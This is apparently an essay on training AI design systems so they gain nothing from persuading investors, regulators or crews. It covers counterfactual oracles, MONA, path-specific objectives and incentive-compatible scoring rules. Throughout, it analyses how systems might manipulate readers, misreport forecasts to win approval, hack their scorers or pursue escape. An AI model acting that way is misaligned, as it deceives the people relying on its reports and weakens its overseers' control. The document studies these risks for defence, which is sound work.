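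The question the company asks the overseer matters as much as who the overseer is. Because the overseer is meant to look ahead, the company might ask whether a letter to an investor will help the project. A truthful overseer may then have to say yes to a misleading letter that is likely to raise money. The system would earn approval for persuasion even though no investor's decision affected its reward. The company should instead ask whether the letter gives the investor true and relevant reasons, and whether the next piece of work would improve the design.

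Even an overseer who can't be fooled would not guarantee safe behaviour. Byrnes expects a capable system to form some preferences about the future anyway, because thinking about consequences helps it predict what auditors will say. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that MONA removes a reason training might produce long-running schemes but does not ensure that the system will have no such schemes.

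### What this training gives up

Byrnes objects more strongly to the loss of capability, which he thinks could be so great that a future system trained this way "just plain can't do anything of significance". He argues from the auditor's ignorance. A system designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The question may be vital, but the auditor would have to learn a great deal about the design and about metallurgy to know that. The auditor also has to pick the question out from perhaps a million similar ones, not just see that it is reasonable, because the system's training doesn't depend on whether the aeroplane ever flies.

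Gathering information is harder still. In another of his examples, the system says it is unsure about a rule on laser safety and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure, so training can reward requests for seeming likely to settle the system's doubts, but not for actually settling them. He adds that auditors will also mark down good ideas that no human understands. His example is the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder.

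Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. They think MONA would have trouble producing move 37, and say that it will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They reply that the reward in Go is perfect, while most real rewards are not. When a system does something baffling and scores well, people may be unable to tell whether it found a brilliant strategy or a fault in the scoring. Farquhar and colleagues would give up some of the brilliant strategies to avoid the faults. In the test-writing task there was no real sacrifice, since the model with the lower measured reward wrote better programs.

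The MONA paper also proves two results about how capable an agent can be under one-step training. With perfect approval, the training finds the best possible strategy for the whole task. With approval based on how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. So MONA is not limited to copying people. But the first result assumes that somebody knows the value of every step, which Byrnes doubts an auditor can know.

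Heath's follow-up relaxed that assumption by replacing the perfect approval in the camera task with approval from simple classifiers, which were trained on examples to predict whether a step would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best system never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. A system that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Most of the settings had only one run, and the runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Longer training might make the system better at the task, more likely to cheat, or both.

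In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the AI systems of that time. They preferred closer monitoring because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Misleading a drug regulator about a side effect seems to be such a case.

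Byrnes based his estimate of the lost performance on a future AI that learns mainly by trial and error, and he warns that it may not apply to language models. The loss also depends on the kind of work. MONA still allows an immediate reward from a physical measurement, so a company can score a molecule with a binding test as soon as the system proposes it. No chemist has to understand why the molecule binds, so the system can still find molecules that experts would not have thought of, as AlphaGo did with move 37 in Go. Performance suffers on long plans, such as a series of experiments that makes sense only after the last result. For those, the company needs to pay auditors who know the project almost as well as the system does.

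## Scoring a design as if its author had not influenced anyone

A judge who scores each step in advance has to forecast how the whole project will go, and such forecasts are poor for long plans. A developer may prefer to wait for real results, but by then people have read the system's words and acted on them. Counterfactual evaluation is meant to use the results while removing the effect of the words. The developer can withhold the output from everyone in a few randomly chosen cases and reward the system only for those. Or the developer can let people read everything, then calculate the score as though they had reacted in some standard way.

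### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Hiding answers was first proposed for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the *counterfactual oracle*, which is designed to be safe even if the system is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it.

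The oracle writes its answer, and chance decides what happens next. Usually the developers switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and read the answer only afterwards. Occasionally they never read it. A program stores the hidden answer, waits for the event in question and compares the answer with what happened. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity the developers asked about, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true expected value. A common one is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)².

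Let *H* be the event that the answer stays hidden. Nobody reads a hidden answer, so it cannot change the outcome:

E[*F* | *H*, *o*] = E[*F* | *H*].

The best answer is therefore E[*F* | *H*], the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating people through the answer cannot increase the reward, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

The random choice must come after the oracle answers, and the oracle must be unable to predict it. Otherwise it could answer carefully in the hidden cases and carelessly in the public ones. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that if the choice is unpredictable, the learner can't tell the two kinds of case apart, so good behaviour in one should carry over to the other. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that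 the method then amounts to ordinary training on examples with known answers, except that training continues while the system is in use and the examples are chosen at random.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on 26 fictional companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. When the forecast was hidden, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. When the forecast was visible, investors and customers reacted to it, and each company made 70% of the profit it would have made with the forecast hidden, plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted. For example, a company that would have made 6 with the forecast hidden made 7.8 when people saw a forecast of 6.

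The oracle's error fell to zero in the hidden cases but not in the public cases, because it was still predicting what would have happened without it. Once the network has learned the hidden profits exactly, its mean squared error in the public cases works out to about 19, a typical miss of more than 4.

That error results from removing the incentive. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to predict 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its forecast would be perfectly accurate, but 4.5 of the profit would exist only because of the forecast.

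### Forecasts of a world nobody lives in

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) considers the drawback of this approach too serious. The forecast describes a world where nobody has read it, so if the outcome depends on what people believe, the forecast does not describe the world its readers are in.

If an oracle must give forecasts that stay true once people hear them, more than one forecast can qualify, and the oracle has to choose among them. Heitzig imagines a founder asking an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 would make the probability 0.1, and announcing 0.9 would make it 0.9, so the oracle's choice determines the startup's chances. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same worry about systems that only make predictions.

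Heitzig's solution is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities, with no choice over which set. It must report the smallest set that contains exactly the results that could follow if readers acted on any part of it. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, this set is a range. It starts at the probability if the oracle gave no answer and ends at the figure people would reach by announcing a forecast, asking again and repeating until the forecast stopped changing. For the company above, the range would run from 6 to 10.5, provided investors react no more strongly to a range than to its top figure.

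The objection matters more for forecasting than for scoring designs. A drug company comparing molecules wants to know which is better, and it can still use the scores if all of them are too low. In the experiment, the hidden forecasts ranked the 26 companies in the same order as their public profits. The order would change only if publicity helped some companies much more than others. Heitzig also notes that set-valued forecasts are hard to reward with a proper scoring rule, so they could not easily replace the hidden cases as a training signal.

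Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose removing the feedback altogether by training a predictor on a fixed collection of data, so that nothing that happens after it releases a prediction affects its training. It may still forecast how people will react to its own predictions, but training gives it no reason to prefer one reaction to another. They prove that, under their assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The assumptions are demanding. In particular, someone has to mark every item in the data as either a direct observation or somebody's claim, and Bengio and colleagues specify what that step must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

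Their guarantee also covers only the predictor. If a company trained a second system to design molecules that the predictor rates highly, that system would be rewarded for designing any molecule the predictor overrates.

### Someone still has to build the hidden design

A company earns its profits whether or not anyone reads a forecast of them, but a drug design has no effect until somebody makes the drug. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, and Armstrong later reminded entrants that each question had to come with an automated way of checking the answer.

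The medical example is still fairly easy because the treatment is given in the question, so doctors can run the trial without seeing the oracle's answer. When the answer is the design, somebody or something has to read it to carry it out. The equation that made the oracle safe also no longer holds, and it shouldn't, since a better design should produce a better result. The developer now needs the design to affect the result through chemistry and physics but not through anyone's opinion of it.

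The company has three main ways to carry out a hidden design.

| Who or what carries it out | How influence can return | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Through the people who set its inputs | Errors in the model |
| Automated laboratory | Through staff who deal with exceptions | Only small, early tests |
| Crew committed in advance | Through every decision left to the crew | Full cost of building, even for bad designs |

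A simulator is the least open to influence of these, because it uses only numbers. An automated laboratory is nearly as hard to influence when everything goes smoothly. But if a synthesis fails, a technician may have to decide whether to try again. If the design file contains a note calling this the most promising molecule of the year, the technician may retry it when they would not retry another molecule. The company can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and removing the notes.

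Before the system produces anything, a committed crew signs a contract to build whatever design the draw hides. Since the crew cannot refuse, the system has nothing to gain by persuading them to start. But they still read the drawings and decide how carefully to work and which faults to report. Suppose a design works 30% of the time with an indifferent crew and 36% of the time with an enthusiastic one. Notes in the margin that make the crew enthusiastic then add 0.06 to the expected reward in a hidden case, while better engineering that raises the chance of success to 40% adds 0.10. Under the ordinary reward for a working result, persuasion added more than four times as much as design work, so the commitment greatly reduces the incentive to persuade the crew but does not remove it.

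However, nobody should promise to build whatever design they are given. A reactor crew cannot lawfully start without a licence, and doctors cannot give patients a molecule that no ethics committee has reviewed. A regulator or committee must therefore read the design and decide whether to approve it, in the same cases that set the reward. This makes hidden building practical for assays, animal studies and test rigs, but mostly impractical for the outcomes the company ultimately cares about.

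The prizewinning entries in Armstrong's contest avoid this problem. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best ones had the oracle predict what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. A drug company could ask which molecule its chemists would choose after a year without the system's help. When the answer stays hidden, the chemists do the year's work, and a program scores the system by how closely its molecule matches theirs. No one has to build anything from the system's answer to score it. When the answer is shown, the company saves a year of work, but the system isn't rewarded for finding a better molecule than the chemists would. One entrant who proposed something similar for research articles added that the oracle might learn to fool the comparison program if that program was a trained model.

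### Funding the recommended project beside a random one

Some choices are hard to score because nobody knows what would have counted as a good result. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of choosing from a list of research projects in different fields. They suggest funding both the project the system recommends and another drawn at random from the list, then rewarding the system according to how much better its choice did. That comparison can be entirely subjective. They proposed this for an oracle that may only pick an item from a fixed list, so it cannot argue for its choice.

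The comparison removes the effect of luck that both projects share, such as a good year for biotechnology. It also removes the effect of the funder's decision, because the company has promised the money in advance. But it does not remove the effect of the recommendation. Suppose two projects each have a 30% chance of success, and managers give the recommended one the best chemists, which raises its chance to 45%. The system earns 0.15 on average for a choice no better than a random one. It can earn more by picking whichever project the managers are most eager to favour.

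The company can fix much of this by funding both projects equally and not telling the staff or the judges which one the system chose. Hiding the choice is easier here than with a new design, because people wrote all the project descriptions and the system only picked one from the list.

Armstrong's *Contest* also gives a version in which the system's answer is sometimes hidden. The company asks the system which team would most consistently beat the others. It commits that, whenever the answer stays hidden, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. No team gets extra help in these cases, because no one has seen a recommendation.

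The weakness is that the company usually doesn't test the recommended team. With ten candidates, that team is one of the two funded in only a fifth of the hidden cases. With the million projects that Armstrong imagines, the recommended team would almost never be funded in those cases. The company could instead ask for the probability that one team would beat another, for every pair of teams. Any pair it funded would then test part of the answer.

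Even then, one comparison is weak evidence of which project is better. If one project succeeds 40% of the time and the other 30%, only the better one succeeds in 28% of comparisons, only the worse one succeeds in 18%, and in the rest both succeed or both fail. The company would need many pairs, and it can only choose among projects that somebody has already proposed.

### When other systems' answers stay public

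Hiding one system's answer does little to prevent influence if people can read another's. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies whose oracles both forecast the price of semiconductors. Each oracle learns from cases in which its own forecast was hidden, but buyers in those cases have usually seen the other company's forecast.

In the 26-company example, suppose investors follow one oracle's forecast whenever the other's is hidden. If the second oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8, so the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. When the second oracle's forecast is hidden in turn, investors follow the 7.8 and the company makes 8.88. The forecasts keep climbing towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure that hiding forecasts was supposed to prevent.

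One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the companies would have to use the same random draw, so that all their forecasts were hidden together. Competitors may not agree to that. If they drew independently and each hid 5% of its forecasts, two companies would both hide their forecasts in only one case in 400, and three companies in only one in 8,000.

Drug companies could have a similar problem even if they forecast nothing. If one system's public letters persuade investors that blocking TNIK is the future of lung medicine, a rival's hidden TNIK molecule may get a more generous test. The rival's system then gains by choosing designs that investors already favor, even though it gains nothing from its own letters.

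A single company can also spoil its hidden cases by asking again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer has been hidden, because the first oracle would anticipate that people will read the second answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words, because the operators wanted to know the answer. A manager whose programme has just lost its best molecule to a random draw will be tempted to do the same.

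A commenter on the *Contest* post suggested asking the oracle to predict the message you would send back to yourself after a week without its help, but then raised a stranger objection. If a hostile AI took control during that week, it would write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to people in the present. Chains of such forecasts could carry a message back from years ahead. After discussing this with another reader, the commenter concluded that users could break these chains by not consulting oracles for a week whenever a one-week answer was hidden, with insurance to help cover the cost. The commenter called this a big improvement, although it does not protect a single forecast.

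For a drug company, such a message is more likely to come from a person. If the system predicts what an outside reviewer would write, anyone who can influence the reviewer in the hidden cases can also influence the prediction in all the other cases.

### Few results, arriving late

The system learns only from hidden cases, and the company can't use the answers in those cases. Rubi and Johannes call this training expensive and slow. Christiano expected that developers could usually use something less demanding than strict random selection, but he was thinking of tasks where a person labels an example, whereas a design may need a year in a laboratory.

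Suppose a company produces 1,000 designs a year, hides 2% of them and tests those, which gives it 20 results a year. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 350 results from each of two systems to tell one whose designs work 40% of the time from one whose designs work 30% of the time. Collecting those 700 results would take 35 years. Hiding and testing half the designs would cut this to about 17 months, but the company would have to run 500 tests a year and leave half its best ideas unread.

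The method therefore suits cheap, quick tests. But for such tests, the developer can often send every design to a machine before anyone reads it, as with the binding test, and then doesn't need a random draw.

### What the trained system might do anyway

Even a perfect reward does not determine what the system learns from it. In a comment on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that some physical machine has to compute the score, and the oracle's output might affect that machine. He wrote that if developers rely on making the machine hard to hack, "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

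Christiano replied that the standard training method would not push the system towards such hacking, so the question belonged to *inner alignment*, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. Dai at first thought that solving this problem would fully answer Turner, but then saw that a system that really wants its answer to match the result could try to change the result. Developers would need a system that behaves as if it had no influence over the result, even when it does, and Dai considered that an unnatural kind of agent for training to produce. He also thought Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful" was wrong or misleading.

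Christiano seems to be right about what the reward encourages, and Dai seems to be right that this guarantees little. In the hidden cases nobody reads the cover letter, so nothing in it affects the score. Training therefore doesn't encourage more manipulative letters, but it also won't correct a habit of overselling, and that more ordinary gap matters sooner for a drug company.

### Holding people's reactions at a baseline

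Many projects cannot hide any of the system's output, because investors need to see it before funding a drug and regulators need to see it before approving a reactor. The company can let these people read the output without rewarding the system for how they react. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* explains how to do this and illustrates it with a small puzzle.

An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking it. Pushing the person into the river earns nothing by itself, but it clears the path, so an ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way.

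The paper calls the person's position *delicate* because it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. So the developer scores each action as if the person had stayed on the path. The short way then earns no points, whatever the agent has done to clear it, so the agent walks the long way for 1 point.

In general, let *a* be the action, *Z* the delicate variable and *ā* a default action. The score for *a* is the reward *a* would earn if *Z* took the value it would have had under *ā* and everything else responded to *a*.

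This differs from punishing the agent for pushing. A penalty of 11 points would also work in the puzzle, but nobody could list a suitable penalty for every way of shifting a regulator's opinion. It also differs from telling the agent to leave people exactly as they are. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent starts from the new situation and takes the short path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested an agent that made a random move 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by mistake, then took the short path, and averaged 1.43 points.

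In the drug example, the implementers' decision takes the place of the person on the path. The chance of implementation starts at 0.20, and the company keeps it at 0.20 when calculating the score.

| How the company scores a working result | At the start | After better design work | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the real chance of implementation | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| With implementation held at 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

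Persuasion may still raise the real chance to 0.50, and more people will then develop the drug, but the system's score remains 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. Only better design work now raises the score, to 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08.

Multiplying every score by 0.20 does not change their order, so in this simple case the company is rewarding quality alone. To do that, it still has to find out whether the designs work, including those nobody chose to develop.

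### Choosing the baseline

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to set the baseline. The most principled is to work out how people would have responded to a trusted default, such as a plain application on a standard form. A rougher way is to forecast how their opinions would have changed on their own. The simplest is to assume their opinions stay as they were at the start, which works if they would not have changed much.

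Predicting how people would respond to the standard form requires simulating them. The simulated reader must see only the form. If it sees the system's own text, the system can learn to persuade it, just as the loan summaries swayed the frozen model.

The baseline also must not depend on the system's actions, even indirectly. Suppose the company updates its figure of 0.20 each year from its own record. If persuasion raises the actual implementation rate to 0.50 this year, next year's designs will all score two and a half times as much. A system that gets credit for next year's rewards then has a reason to persuade people this year.

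An error that affects every design equally does little harm. If the true adoption rate is 0.10 instead of 0.20, every score is twice as high as it should be, but the ranking does not change. Errors that differ between kinds of design are worse because they can change the ranking. Suppose the company believes that doctors would adopt 30% of tablets but only 20% of injections. A tablet that works 25% of the time then scores 0.075, higher than the 0.07 for an injection that works 35% of the time. If doctors would adopt both equally often, the company is training its system to prefer the worse drug.

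Experiments cannot determine these figures in general because, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note, no experiment can identify the effect they want to reward beyond a single time step. For example, the score should count how a drug trial's results help doctors dose the drug, but not how they sway the regulator. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give doctors the results for the new molecule and the regulator the results for the default one, within the same trial. A simulator can run both versions at once, but then the score depends on the simulator.

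### When the causal diagram leaves something out

The company also has to decide which variables are delicate and draw the arrows around them. If it holds the investor's and the regulator's decisions at a baseline but forgets the technicians who run the stability tests, a letter that excites the technicians can still raise the measured quality, and the system's score will rise with it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would benefit it in the real environment. Earlier definitions were mostly based on whether the system could gain by influence according to the causal structure it was trained on. Under the broader definition, a company that keeps whichever version of its system gets the most approvals has created an incentive for influence, even if the causal diagram of the system's training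 shows none.

Removing an incentive also does not prevent accidental influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on a simulated recommender system, treating users' interests as delicate. All three baselines slowed the drift in those interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more computing time. But the interests still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

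The paper calls a variable *stable* if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, but it offers no way to prove that one is. An experienced regulator with access to the raw data may be fairly stable. A small investor who reads one enthusiastic summary is probably not, even if the system had nothing to gain from the enthusiasm.

### Merits that the score leaves out

A fixed baseline ignores implementers' good reasons for favouring a design as well as their bad ones. When competent implementers notice the better drug, as in the earlier version of the example, the expected reward for a working result rises to 0.10, but a company that holds implementation at 0.20 still awards 0.08. The 0.02 difference might reflect something the company wants, such as a tablet that doctors are more willing to prescribe because patients can take it at home.

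*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) reports a similar problem in language models. The goal was a model whose answers ignored pressure, phrasing and prestige but still changed in response to real evidence. A model trained only to resist learned to withstand pressure in wordings it had not seen, but it almost stopped responding to evidence, scoring 0.01 on that measure. Fine-tuning achieved both aims only when the training specified both.

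The company can likewise specify which influences should count, by cutting the arrow from the system's letter to the implementers and keeping the arrow from the design itself. In practice, a panel would see each design on the standard form, with facts that an independent laboratory has checked, and the panel's acceptance rate would replace the fixed 0.20. The better drug then receives its full 0.10, and a persuasive letter still adds nothing to the score.

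But this gives up part of the guarantee, because the system can again raise its reward by influencing people's decisions, this time by choosing features that look reassuring on the form. The company has to decide whether the merits it recovers are worth that risk. They probably are when the panel can verify what it likes about a design, such as whether the drug comes as a tablet, but probably not when the panel is responding to a general impression of safety.

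Neither version rewards the system for explaining its design well. The score is the same whether the system describes a side effect honestly or misleadingly, so a company that wants an honest account has to ask for it and check it separately.

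## Using real results without paying for a yes

A company that wants an honest account of a design can ask the system how likely the design is to work, then compare the answer with what happens. Real results can expose errors that every reviewer missed. But results usually exist only for designs that people agreed to carry out, so a company that rewards the system for good results also rewards it for getting people to agree. Several reward rules still use real results but remove some or all of what the system gains from agreement.

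### How far advance ratings can mislead

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some generated by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the researchers carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
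|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Reviewers who saw the finished work scored the AI ideas 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, though that difference was not statistically significant. These later reviewers had experiments to go on, while the earlier ones often had to speculate about results. The earlier effectiveness scores were about right for the human ideas but far too high for the AI ones. The gap between advance and later ratings may be smaller for newer models, but training a system on advance ratings would probably widen it, because the system would learn what looks effective.

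*RLHS* (2025) tested a compromise between immediate ratings and real results. People usually rate a language model's advice as soon as they read it, but here evaluators first saw a simulation of its consequences. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way served users' interests significantly better than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

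MONA doesn't let its overseer use this kind of hindsight, because a reaction that the system caused could then raise its score. The danger is smaller when the consequences expose bad advice. An investor who was misled into funding a useless molecule would rate the letter lower after the trial failed, but one who was misled into funding a good molecule would still be pleased, so hindsight discourages only the deceptions that end badly. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes, and a drug project is one of those.

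### Paying for an accurate forecast

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster no reason to report anything but their real belief. Under a *strictly proper* rule, any report that differs from that belief lowers the forecaster's expected score. Proper scoring rules are also used to reward the counterfactual oracle's hidden answers.

The *Brier score* is a strictly proper rule based on squared error. Let *r* be the reported probability that a design works, and let *y* be 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The score is −(*r* − *y*)². If the system believes the probability is *p*, it expects a score of

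−*p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The first term reflects how uncertain the design is, and the report cannot change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *r* equals *p*. If a system believes 0.45 and reports 0.60, the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225.

The scoring rule rewards honesty about a design, whatever the design's quality. A system that proposes a useless molecule and predicts with near certainty that it will fail scores almost perfectly. A company would therefore have to reward design quality separately, for instance based on laboratory tests, and use the scoring rule only for the system's account of its work.

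### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, dropped that assumption. In his example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster how likely rain is, and rents a banquet hall if the reported chance is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. When the true chance is just below the threshold, a small exaggeration makes the forecast only slightly less accurate and wins the booking.

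A drug company can face the same problem. Suppose it gains $4 million if it approves a design that works, loses $6 million if it approves one that fails, and breaks even if it declines. It should approve a design whenever the chance of success is above 0.60. Suppose also that the system values approval at *v* = 0.04, in units of the accuracy score. If the system estimates a 0.45 chance of success, reporting 0.60 lowers its accuracy score by 0.0225 but gains it 0.04 from approval. Lying benefits the system whenever its estimate is below 0.60 by less than the square root of *v*, which is 0.20, so the company ends up approving every design that the system estimates has more than a 0.40 chance of success.

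Boutilier's remedy is to pay the forecaster

*S*(*r*, *y*) − *b*,

where *S* is a proper score and *b* is whatever the forecaster gains from the decision actually taken. The gain and the deduction cancel, leaving only the proper score. He proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form. The forecaster does not need to know the bar in advance, because the company can promise to make the right deduction once it has decided. Keeping the bar secret without a deduction weakens the incentive to lie but does not remove it.

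If the company itself wrote an approval bonus into the training reward, the deduction is the same as deleting the bonus. Boutilier's rule is more useful when the gain comes from somewhere else, as when managers keep the version of the system that wins the most approvals. Then the company has to estimate the gain, and an error in either direction gives the system a reason to misreport. If the company deducts 0.03 when approval is worth 0.04, the system still gains 0.01 from approval. That makes lies of up to 0.10 worthwhile, so designs above 0.50 get approved. If the company deducts 0.05, the system loses 0.01 when a design is approved, so it understates designs between 0.60 and 0.70 to avoid approval.

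Boutilier puts a limit on this damage. If the company knows each of the forecaster's gains to within some margin, and always estimates from the same point in the range, the forecaster can't gain more than that margin by lying. The lies are also mostly near the bar, where a wrong decision harms the company least.

### Raising the bar instead

A company may have no way to deduct the gain, perhaps because another team fixed the system's reward earlier. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that it can often still make the right decisions by asking for a higher forecast than it needs. The bar belongs where a design that only just deserves approval would lose exactly as much accuracy by exaggerating as approval is worth. Under the Brier score that is

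bar = break-even + √*v*.

With a break-even of 0.60 and *v* at 0.04, the bar is 0.80.

| System's real belief | Cost of claiming 0.80 | Best report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | Reject |
| 0.59 | 0.0441 | 0.59 | Reject |
| 0.61 | 0.0361 | 0.80 | Approve |
| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.80 | Approve |
| 0.90 | No need to lie | 0.90 | Approve |

The company approves exactly the designs it should, although the system lies about every design between 0.60 and 0.80. The bar depends on the scoring rule but not on how many good and bad designs the system produces. Under the logarithmic score, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the bar is about 0.73 for the same two numbers.

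A committee whose chance of approval rises gradually with the forecast can do equally well if the rise is steep enough. In this example, the chance could rise linearly from 0 at a forecast of 0.70 to 1 at 0.80. A gentler slope causes mistakes, but Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall, so a slope that is slightly too gentle does almost no harm.

No approval threshold works if approval is worth too much. For a design with a 0.60 chance of success, the break-even point, claiming certainty lowers the expected score by only (1 − 0.60)², or 0.16. If approval is worth more than 0.16, the AI will also claim certainty for designs below break-even. The company can respond by approving only some of the designs forecast as certain. If approval is worth 0.25, approving 64% of them at random reduces its expected value to 0.16. This keeps out designs below 0.60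 but also rejects 36% of those that deserve approval. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because a certain forecast that proves wrong receives an infinite penalty.

All of this requires knowing *v*, and Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that *v* depends on the system's training and that an overseer can only estimate it. If approval is actually worth 0.09, a bar of 0.80 lets through every design above 0.50. The company could check its results for exaggeration, but Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that detecting an exaggeration of size *d* takes on the order of 1/*d*² outcomes. For an exaggeration of 0.10, that means roughly 100 finished projects, more than most drug companies will ever have.

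The inflated forecasts can also mislead people other than the company. If an investor sees a forecast of 0.80 for a design whose real chance of success is 0.61, the company's higher bar doesn't protect the investor. When other people will rely on the forecast, the company needs it to be honest. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this requires charging the system exactly what approval is worth to it, as Boutilier's rule does.

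### Results for the designs that nobody chose

Their model also penalizes the system for inaccuracy on every report, which assumes that the company learns how rejected designs would have performed. The mayor learns whether it rained regardless of where the ceremony took place, but a drug company that rejects a molecule usually learns nothing more about it.

Suppose the company keeps the bar at 0.80 but gives rejected designs a score of zero, because it has no results for them. The system's expected score for an approved design is now 0.04 for approval minus the expected Brier loss, which is *p*(1 − *p*) even for an honest forecast. This score is positive only when *p* is above about 0.96. For nearly every promising design, the system would score better by reporting a low figure so that the company rejects it.

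When the company is choosing between designs, even an adviser with no stake in the choice can exploit the lack of results for the rejected designs. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to drugs. Molecule A works with probability 0.50 and molecule B with probability 0.25. The company develops whichever has the higher forecast and pays the adviser by the logarithmic score on that molecule alone. If the adviser is honest, the company develops A and the adviser expects a score of −0.69. If the adviser claims that A has only a 0.20 chance, the company develops B and never tests A, so the lie isn't discovered. The adviser then expects a better score, −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

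Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single adviser does best by being honest.

Chen, Kash and colleagues later showed that the decision-maker can restore the adviser's incentive to be honest by giving every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company develops the better-looking molecule 90% of the time and the other molecule 10% of the time, and divides each score by the probability with which it chose that molecule. Averaged over the random choice, each molecule's score then counts once, whichever molecule the adviser makes look better. An honest adviser averages −0.69 for A and −0.56 for B, a total of −1.26. The lie about A lowers the average for A to −0.92 and the total to −1.48.

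Like funding a random project beside the recommended one, this method requires somebody to carry out designs that nobody favours. Hudson doubts that people can commit to sufficiently bad options. Making the random choice rarer does not help much, because the few scores it produces must then be multiplied by a larger number. With a 1% chance, the company multiplies each of those scores by 100 and needs a great many projects before the average is informative. Random selection is practical for choosing which molecules to synthesise and test in a dish, but hardly for choosing which to give to patients.

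### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution avoids random choices by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's pay is its accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. For each option, the company believes whichever forecast it would prefer to be true, and it takes the option that then looks best.

Suppose two systems advise on molecules A and B, and one falsely reports that A has only a 0.20 chance of success. The other gives its honest estimate of 0.50, so the company still develops A. The first system scores −0.92 and the second −0.69, and subtracting the second score from the first leaves the dishonest system with −0.22. Even if it could steer the company to B, it would gain nothing, because B's predictable failure would raise both scores equally. Hudson proves that this arrangement always leads the company to its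 preferred option, and that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. In small simulated tests, zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a system had already learned, faster than training that only took away the reward for manipulating.

The harm can be worse than a wasted trial. In Hudson's hospital example, a patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single predictor rewarded for accuracy does best by claiming that extra care would make death even more likely. The hospital then withholds the care, and the predictor scores well because a 90% chance of death is easier to forecast than a 20% one.

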